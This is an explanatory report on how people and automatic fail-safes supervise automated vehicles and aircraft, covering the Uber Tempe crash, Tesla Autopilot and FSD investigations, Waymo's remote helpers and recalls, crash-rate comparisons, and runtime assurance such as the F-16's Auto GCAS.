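The NTSB found that the operator's failure to watch the road was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight contributed. Only the operator, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

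In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) used the title phrase for cases where a person is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by EPIC, a network of ethnographers.

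The Tempe crash fits the idea only partly. Vasquez did have some control, because she chose to stream a show and could have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. But Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe, and its own records showed that some of them would look at their phones. It could expect that one of them would eventually look down at the wrong moment, even if it could not know which one. Punishing that operator does little to protect other pedestrians. The second operator and the live attention monitoring that Uber introduced afterwards probably do more.

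### Why watching is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983, in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. The person has to take over in the most difficult situations, with skills that have faded because the machine does the routine work. The person must also watch for rare failures, but Bainbridge thought even a highly motivated person could not do this effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening.

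Her half-hour figure came from research on vigilance. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, prompted by the work of radar operators in the Royal Air Force, people watched a pointer move in single steps around a blank dial. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which it did 12 times each half hour. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. Driving offers more to look at than a blank dial, so the figures may not carry over to cars, but an operator on her 74th trip round the same loop has a fairly similar task.

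Better software can make drivers worse at supervising it. Research cited by the NTSB found that people detect a smaller share of a system's failures when failures are rare. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and its driver misses 10 percent of them, causing 10 crashes. An update cuts the mistakes to 10, but the driver, who now trusts the car, misses half, causing 5 crashes. The update has removed 90 percent of the mistakes but only half the crashes. If the driver stops watching altogether, all 10 mistakes cause crashes, as many as before the update.

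Other experiments measure how long drivers take to resume control after an alert. In 2017 Eriksson and Stanton put 26 people in a simulated car travelling at 70 mph and asked them to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds when they had been reading, and the slowest person took more than 25 seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues reviewed 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, and less in urgent situations.

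At 30 metres per second (67 mph), a car travels 90 metres if the driver takes three seconds to respond to an alert. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 64 metres, so the alert has to come at least 154 metres before a stationary obstacle. For a driver who needs six seconds, it has to come at least 244 metres before. These studies measure the delay from an alert, but a supervising driver often has to notice the mistake without one.

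### Tesla's supervised systems

Tesla owners do a job like Vasquez's, but no employer trains or checks them. The NTSB named driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Tesla monitored drivers by detecting their hands on the steering wheel, and some drivers found this system easy to fool, according to AgriNews (2023). Detecting a driver's hands also doesn't show where the driver is looking.

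In December 2023 Tesla recalled every US car with Autopilot. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", as NHTSA later quoted it. Tesla issued a software update that added more alerts and checks. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could also lose the use of automatic steering, according to Teslarati. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars had the update by January 2026.

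That is 99 percent of the cars, but the figure doesn't show whether their drivers now watch the road. NHTSA opened an inquiry into that question in April 2024, when it closed its original investigation. It had reviewed 956 crashes and found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. In 211 of the crashes, by the agency's count, the front of a Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit more slowly. Most of those drivers presumably could have overridden Autopilot in time but did not.

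A Florida jury had to divide the blame for a crash in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee alone, saying his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. If so, McGee made things worse by overriding the system while he was not looking at the road.

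On August 1, 2025, the jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). About $43 million was compensation and $200 million was punitive damages. The jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and the rest on Tesla. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's conclusion that Autopilot contributed to the crash, according to Bolado's *Tesla Can't Escape $243M Autopilot Crash Verdict* (2026).

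Tesla has appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages. The US Chamber of Commerce objects that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Both groups filed their arguments in July, and the Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), then listed the appeal as pending. If the verdict stands, carmakers will find it harder to use the driver's duty to watch as a complete defence, but drivers will still carry much of the blame. In July 2026 Texas authorities charged a Tesla driver with manslaughter after his car hit a house and killed a woman, according to Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). TechSpot's *NHTSA opens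 new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reported that he had told deputies a driver-assistance system was on. Whether he is in a moral crumple zone depends on what that system did and whether he could have stopped it.

FSD handles more of the driving than Autopilot, and NHTSA has several investigations into it. One concerns glare, dust and other conditions that blind its cameras, the only sensors it uses to see the road. FSD has a program to detect these failures and warn the driver, like the novelty detectors described earlier. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the program failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a newer version might have made a difference in three of the nine. In March 2026 the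 agency moved to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, a step it must complete before it can seek a recall, according to the Reuters article *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, published by KSL.

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened another investigation, into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. It covered 58 incidents by March 2026, according to Electrek. Software that misreads a red light won't alert the driver, because it hasn't detected a problem.

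Reported crashes have risen. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in November. These counts cannot show whether the systems are becoming more dangerous, since people may be using them for more miles. The public versions of the federal records are also redacted, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the driver had a fair chance to intervene.

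### Does supervised driving reduce crashes?

Tesla says its supervised cars crash less than other cars. In late 2025 it reported roughly one major collision per 5 million miles with FSD, against one per 700,000 miles for American drivers overall. Much of that gap may have nothing to do with FSD. Teslas are newer than the average car and have automatic emergency braking, and drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Road type also affects such comparisons. Tesla had earlier claimed that crashes were 43 percent rarer with Autopilot than with simpler assistance, but transport researcher Noah Goodall found that the advantage shrank to 10 percent once he allowed for the larger share of Autopilot miles driven on freeways. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, concluded in 2024 that there was little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, though this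 doesn't settle whether today's better software does.

The evidence is much stronger for emergency braking, where the person drives and the machine monitors. Jessica Cicchino of the same institute found in 2017 that cars with a collision warning and automatic braking had about half as many rear-end crashes as similar cars without them. Boredom does not affect a machine's monitoring, so this division of labour avoids Bainbridge's problem. The finding also suggests that a supervised car should keep an independent emergency brake, which Uber's car did not.

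Monitoring the driver can help too. Hickman and Hanowski (2011) studied two American trucking companies that put cameras in their cabs and had managers coach drivers on the recordings. Incidents such as sudden braking and swerving fell by 38 percent at one company and 52 percent at the other. Most of these incidents were not crashes, and the coaching may have mattered more than the cameras. Automatic alerts without a manager are easier to work around. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 people who used Autopilot for a month learned the timing of its reminders, and some did other things between reminders.

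European rules now address where drivers look as well as whether their hands are on the wheel. Since July 2026, every new car sold in the European Union has needed a system that warns drivers who look away for too long, or about 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h. A United Nations regulation adds requirements for cars that steer themselves under supervision, including warnings that escalate if the driver stays disengaged. American regulators have relied more on investigations and recalls after crashes.

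In the last seconds before the Tempe crash, the European warning would have sounded too late for Vasquez to stop. She looked down six seconds before impact, so it would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and she had to be braking fully about half a second later. But it would also have sounded earlier in the trip, including when she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same road. If those warnings had also gone to a supervisor, as they do in the system Uber installed after the crash, the supervisor could have told her to return about 20 minutes before she reached Herzberg.

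## Driverless cars with remote helpers

Nobody in a driverless taxi can take the wheel. If the software cannot determine what to do, the car can stop or send a question to a remote helper. Stopping gives the helper time to think, which a supervising driver often lacks. But a stopped car can block a street, and a helper who sees the scene only through cameras can answer wrongly. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company.

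### How a driverless car gets help

*Remote assistance* is help from a person elsewhere who advises the car but does not steer it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's helpers do not watch the cars continuously. They answer specific requests from a car's software, which can use or reject their advice. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half the helpers worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Only a US team that deals with crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car, as Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reported.

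The software determines when to involve a person, so a helper can correct only the mistakes that the software flags as possible. If the software classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, it doesn't send the helper a question.

Helpers are also too slow for emergencies. The median one-way delay on Waymo's connection is about 150 milliseconds for American helpers and 250 for those abroad. A car at 30 mph travels about 3 metres in 250 milliseconds. If the helper then takes ten seconds to study the scene and answer, the car travels another 134 metres.

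*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats connection delays as a serious danger. They could be dangerous at Tesla, which told the senator that its helpers can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Where helpers only advise, their thinking time matters more than the connection delay, and the car has to move slowly or stop while it waits.

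All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help. In 2023, Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, wrote that its cars were getting remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. At 3 percent, 100 cars would keep three helpers busy on average. Without current figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of a company's safety record is due to its software and how much to its helpers.

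When a car cannot continue, it is supposed to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which the SAE standard defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car usually pulls over to the side of the road. Several companies told Markey that their cars would do so if they could not reach a helper in time. A Level 4 car has to reach this condition by itself.

The standard sets no minimum for how safe the stopping place must be. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add one. He argues that if a car pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 may be the more appropriate label, since the car still depends on a person to resolve the problem.

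### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked but still hit her at nearly 19 mph before stopping. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

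The car was programmed to reach a minimal risk condition after a collision. Clearing the road makes sense after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a live lane can cause another crash. Cruise's software therefore kept the car in place or pulled it over depending on the type of collision. It misclassified this one as a side impact and pulled the car over.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the woman's legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras, but the software did not keep track of her. The firm concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. A remote helper could hardly have intervened in time, since the dragging lasted only a few seconds.

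Staying still after a crash also carries risks, because another car may hit the stationary one or an ambulance may need to get past. But a fail-safe that moves the car relies on the software's perception of its surroundings just after that perception has gone wrong, while staying still gives a person time to check what is around the car.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, after braking from 17 mph. The child had minor injuries, and the car stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a helper in Michigan called the emergency services before directing the car to the kerb. The helper did nothing to prevent the collision but could manage the aftermath, because nothing further had to happen within seconds.

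Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a similar crash. It estimated that without the change, such a collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few developers could find such a rare fault through road tests before release, but a large fleet would encounter it fairly soon. Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026. At that pace, such a fault would cause a crash once every two or three weeks to once every six months.

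California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights along major roads. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the software sometimes sent a request for a remote helper to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

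Suppose ten helpers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day the cars send 10 a minute, and most get an answer almost at once. A blackout then raises the rate to 30 a minute for half an hour.

| Minutes after the blackout begins | New requests per minute | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | None |
| 10 | 30 | 100 | 5 minutes |
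| 30 | Falls from 30 to 10 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 45 | 10 | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 60 | 10 | 0 | None |

The backlog grows by 10 requests a minute during the spike and shrinks by 10 a minute afterwards, so a half-hour spike causes an hour of delays. Real delays may be shorter, because a waiting car sends no further requests, or longer, because it may block other cars that then need help too.

On a normal day this staffing would look generous. If cars ask for help independently of one another, at an average of 10 requests a minute, more than 20 will arrive in only about one minute in 600, and the helpers will soon catch up. In a blackout the requests are no longer independent, because many cars need help for the same reason at the same time. Backup staff can then fail just when the cars need them, as backup software can fail along with the main software if both learned from the same data.

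Before Waymo had explained what happened, Smith suggested that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests might be inadequate. He also noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. A helper who answers requests in the order they arrive may clear a car to move while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer. Releasing the front car first would be quicker, but the software would have to treat the cars as one traffic jam instead of a list of separate requests.

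Smith raised other possibilities, including a mobile network failure and cars rejecting the advice they received. Waymo's account supports the queueing explanation, but it leaves out how many helpers were working and how long the cars waited.

As the blackout continued, Waymo suspended its service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it first deployed the cars. It has since given the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively, and promised better emergency plans and training for firefighters and police.

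Cutting the number of requests is cheaper than hiring helpers for a spike that may come once a year. In the example above, if two-thirds of the requests were unnecessary, removing them would leave only 10 a minute even during the blackout. But each request Waymo removes is one less chance for a person to catch a mistake. The requests did little for safety if helpers almost always agreed with the car, but Waymo has not published how often they answered "no" at a dark signal.

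Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that after such a response to a blackout, regulators would be derelict if they did not demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An update about power cuts does not provide that proof, because an earthquake could also disable the phone network and litter the roads with debris. Thousands of cars might then try to pull over at once, with no helper to advise them, on roads that firefighters would need.

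The problem will also grow with the fleet. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* links to a report that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At the February 2026 ratio of helpers to cars, it would need about 470 helpers on duty. If it has fewer, less help will be available for each car, including on days when many cars need it.

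### School buses in Austin

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began setting off again too early after stopping for school buses.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The software had long included a feature that moved a car out of the way if it was holding up a bus or another priority vehicle. In mid-September Waymo widely released an update that changed how the software predicted what others on the road would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, so the car drove on. The older feature caused this problem only in combination with the new predictions, and tests of each part alone tend to miss such interactions.

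Waymo found the cause in October and updated its cars between November 5 and November 17. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. In December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 cars. It owns them all and had already updated them, so no car had to visit a garage.

The violations continued, and one involved a helper. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, in clear weather, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of the road. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a helper in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

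In this case the software did the right thing, and a person overrode it. The NTSB has not yet established why the helper was wrong. Markey's report raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the helper an outdated picture, but a typical delay of a fraction of a second could hardly explain a wrong answer to a stopped car. Perhaps the image was poor, the helper was hurrying through a queue, or passing the bus seemed safe because four other vehicles had already done so.

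Waymo, like the other companies, told Markey that its software can reject a helper's suggestion. That protection is strongest when the software has good evidence of its own, such as a clear view of a pedestrian in the suggested path. When the software requests help because its confidence in the answer is low, the protection is weakest and the software is most likely to rely on the helper.

The threshold rule from email filtering suggests a different default. Suppose driving past a bus that is still loading is 1,000 times as bad as waiting too long behind one. The car should then go only if the probability that the bus is still loading is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 percent. One helper's "No" will rarely justify that much confidence if the cameras have detected something like a stop arm. The software could require a second helper to agree, or keep the car waiting until the lights go off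 or the bus leaves.

Nobody outside Waymo knows how many wrong moves its helpers have prevented. Investigators examine a helper's wrong answer when an incident follows, but there is usually no public record of the right ones. The Austin case shows that a helper can make a decision worse, but not how often this happens.

Austin's school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo's cars, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing. The NTSB also investigated a violation on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

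On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether the recall had fixed the fault. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is hidden in the public filing and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. NHTSA may therefore find that the first update failed and that a later one worked. It also has to separate software errors from helpers' errors, because an update that stops the software from misjudging a bus doesn't prevent a helper from misreading one.

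### Closed freeway lanes

Remote assistance and stopping are both poorly suited to freeways. A car at 65 mph travels about 290 metres while a helper takes ten seconds to answer. If it stops in a live lane, another car may hit it from behind. The software therefore has to recognise a closed lane by itself, which Waymo's often failed to do.

On April 11 and 19, 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a ramp closure and into planned construction zones. On May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the construction zone, put more weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. On May 19 a Waymo committee restricted freeway driving. Waymo updated its software in June to make cars slow down when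 they detected a possible construction zone, and resumed freeway driving on June 25. It also gave helpers more ways to assist a car that had entered a construction zone.

The problem recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 5, three of its cars entered a construction closure on Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026).

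Another car tried to overtake highway patrol officers during a *traffic break*, in which they weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan points out that the officers impose a temporary rule that appears on no sign. He was confused when he first encountered a traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. A traffic break resembles the uncertain situations for which Cummings wanted human judgement, but the car was moving too fast for a remote helper to provide it.

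On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its cars still drive on city streets. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reported that the California restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

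On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned closed lanes. The other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer directing traffic before something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

| Recall filed | Fault | Cars | Waymo's remedy | Later results |
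|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2025 | Driving on before a school bus has finished loading | 3,067 | Software update in November 2025 | Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the update |
| July 2, 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update in June | Eleven closed-lane incidents from October 1 to November 9 |
| November 19, 2026 | Entering and staying in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving for now | No software fix by November 30 |
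| November 19, 2026 | Responding wrongly to people directing traffic | 4,488 | Software update completed on November 6 | Too early to judge |

The incidents clustered partly because the cars share their software, but that shared software also lets a few people override the whole fleet. No authority could take 4,488 human drivers off the freeway at once and keep them off until they had learned to recognise a closure.

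That override works only if someone is willing to use it. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving a day after seven cars made the same mistake. In the autumn, the company tried narrower corrections and restrictions, and the incidents continued for about six weeks until the state acted.

### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo's cars have nevertheless had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a company analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which Fortune reported in November. For serious crashes, the company's figure is 95 percent fewer, according to Rivers.

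The method compares two rates:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's injury crashes ÷ Waymo's miles) ÷ (human injury crashes ÷ human miles)

Waymo counts the crashes involving its own cars that it has to report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, its researchers use police crash records and mileage estimates from the areas where Waymo operates. They leave out lorries and motorcycles and give more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human figure to account for crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32 percent of injury crashes.

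If human drivers had 4 injury crashes per million miles on these roads, they would have 1,080 in 270 million miles, and 82 percent fewer would be 194. Chance alone could plausibly put that count anywhere between about 167 and 221, a reduction of 80 to 85 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

A mistake in the human crash rate could matter more. If Waymo's researchers did not adjust for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall by 32 percent and the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82, which is still large. But the human rate also includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. A sober, attentive person in a new car would be harder to beat, and arguably the fairer comparison for someone deciding whether to drive home or take a robotaxi.

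The insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims for Waymo's cars over 25.3 million miles with those for human drivers, and found 92 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo. Liability claims leave out most crashes that were someone else's fault, so this is a different test that also favors Waymo's cars, though Waymo employees took part in it.

In 2024, Abdel-Aty and Ding of the University of Central Florida compared the circumstances of 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with those of 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated vehicles generally did better, but they were about five times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk and twice as likely in turns. The data covered several companies' vehicles, including cars with a supervising driver, and the study did not compare crashes per mile. The result is therefore weak evidence against Waymo's figure, but it is a reason to ask whether the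 cars do worse than human drivers in some conditions even if they do better on average.

Deaths are so rare that Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they prevent them. By the rule of three, even 270 million miles without a death would not rule out a rate as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the American average that Kalra and Paddock used. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Although the Waymo did nothing wrong, counting that death raises the highest rate that the record does not rule out to about 1.8 per 100 million miles. Koopman has long argued, for much the same reason, that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis save lives. The fall in serious crashes suggests that they probably do, but a rare software fault could cause deaths that ordinary crash figures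 do not predict.

The injury rate is also little guide to the failures described above, because the blackout queue, the bus that the Austin car passed and the eleven autumn incidents in closed lanes involved no known injuries. Passing the bus could still have ended badly if a child had run out from behind it. These failures do not show that Waymo is more dangerous than people overall, since five other vehicles passed the same bus.

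The driving system also changed over those miles. Waymo had driven about 100 million of them when the September 2025 update introduced the school-bus fault, and nobody could have predicted that fault from the good record up to then. The 82 percent also reflects any contribution from the helpers, and the decisions to take cars off roads they handled badly. Waymo would have to publish how often its helpers intervene, and how often their answers change what a car does, to show whether the cars would be as safe without that help.

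## Automatic fail-safes in aircraft

A driverless car in trouble can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and a pilot may react too late to save it. Aviation engineers therefore often give a simple program the power to take control from the pilot or software flying it. They call this *runtime assurance* because the program enforces safety while the aircraft is in use, whereas testing and proof try to establish it beforehand.

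### The Simplex architecture

The classic design for runtime assurance is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described in 1995. A primary controller does the ordinary flying and may be too complex to verify, like a neural network or a human pilot. A backup controller is designed only to bring the aircraft to safety. A monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to cross a limit, and a switch selects which controller's commands reach the aircraft.

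Suppose a neural network flies a drone that must stay above 100 metres. Many times a second, the monitor calculates where the network's next command would put the drone a moment later. It then simulates the backup's recovery manoeuvre from that point. If the drone would stay above 100 metres, the network's command goes through; otherwise, the backup takes over.

This rule lets engineers prove, without analyzing the network, that the backup can always save the drone. The drone starts in a state from which the backup can save it, and the switch accepts only commands that lead to another such state. Engineers can therefore retrain the network without redoing the proof. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the drone, so it doesn't guarantee safety if the real drone behaves too differently from the model.

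The monitor has to switch to the backup before the aircraft reaches the safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. The switch therefore has to happen at the edge of what *Certified Control* (2021) calls the recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. For a simple machine, engineers can work out this region in advance and store it. An aircraft has so many variables that the monitor usually has to simulate the recovery during the flight, and the forecast gets less reliable the further ahead it extends.

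Designers also have to decide when to return control to the primary controller. An *unlatched* system returns it as soon as the danger signal clears. The drone's network might then descend again, and control could switch back and forth several times a second. A *latched* system keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as the course ahead being clear or a human operator having investigated the problem. An operator who is far too slow to prevent a crash can still judge well when to return control.

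All this relies on the monitor, the switch and the backup being correct, so designers usually keep them simple. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system whose backup need not always be correct. The system checks each recovery plan that the backup proposes, and if a new plan fails, it can follow the last one that passed. Even a neural network can therefore serve as the backup. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16 fighters without collisions, although they occasionally issued unsafe commands.

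Runtime assurance also adds parts that can break and software that attackers can target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would be enough on its own, or where engineers can check the primary controller exhaustively.

### The height needed to pull up

A short calculation shows how much a slow response costs. If an aircraft descends at speed v, and its pilot or software takes t seconds to start pulling up with an upward acceleration a, it loses a height of

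v × t + v² ÷ (2a).

During the delay, the aircraft keeps descending at speed v, which gives the first term. It then takes v/a seconds to stop descending, at an average speed of v/2, which gives the second.

An aircraft descending at 50 m/s and accelerating upward at 20 m/s² loses 62.5 metres before it stops descending. A backup that needs one second to respond must start responding no lower than 112.5 metres, while a person who needs three seconds must start no lower than 212.5 metres.

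| Descent speed | Pull-up alone | With a one-second delay | With a three-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 62.5 m | 112.5 m | 212.5 m |
| 100 m/s | 250 m | 350 m | 550 m |

These heights include no safety margin, and a real aircraft may have to roll upright before it can pull up. The model also has to match the aircraft. If damage halved the available acceleration, the backup in the first row would need 175 metres, and a monitor still set to 112.5 metres would act too late.

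Because the software responds faster than a person, it can also wait longer, which leaves the pilot more room to fly low on purpose.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used this kind of override since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control from the pilot of an F-16 when the plane is about to hit the ground. Fighter pilots can pass out in hard turns, lose track of which way is up or concentrate too long on a target. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that flying an undamaged plane into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

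Auto GCAS is hand-written software, not a trained system. It combines the plane's position, a model of its performance and a digital map of the terrain to continuously predict the path the plane would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. If that path would come within a safety buffer of the terrain, the software carries out the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the plane is clear. In Simplex terms, the pilot has the role of the complex, unverifiable controller.

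In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and his plane dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, knew what was wrong but had no way to take control of the student's plane. He ordered the student over the radio to recover three times, as the plane passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then pulled the plane out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Since the plane had been losing at least 900 feet a second, another three seconds would have used up most or all of that height.

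Hobbs and colleagues explain that the designers' first priority was for the system to do no harm, their second was for it not to interfere, and their third was for it to prevent collisions. It does not activate during landings or mid-air refuelling, or when the plane is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to do so, and they would then lose its protection in a real emergency.

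In 1995, researchers studied what pilots would regard as a nuisance by having them dive at the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the software should take over less than 1.5 seconds before the last point at which it can avoid the ground. In the 50 m/s example, that point is at 112.5 metres, so an acceptable recovery starts below 187.5 metres. A warning that leaves a person three seconds to respond has to come at 212.5 metres, which is too early by this standard. At least in this simplified case, any warning early enough for a slow pilot would annoy an alert one.

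Pilots who want to fly especially low can choose a mode with smaller buffers and less protection. They can also interrupt a recovery or start one themselves.

The designers also planned for bad data. A faulty navigation unit could in principle make the software roll the plane upside down and pull it into the ground, so Auto GCAS does not activate if a subsystem it relies on has failed. It fails open, leaving the pilot in charge. MCAS on the 737 MAX, by contrast, kept acting on data from a faulty sensor. Failing open is reasonable when the pilot is probably awake, but a pilotless aircraft flown by a neural network would need a different fallback.

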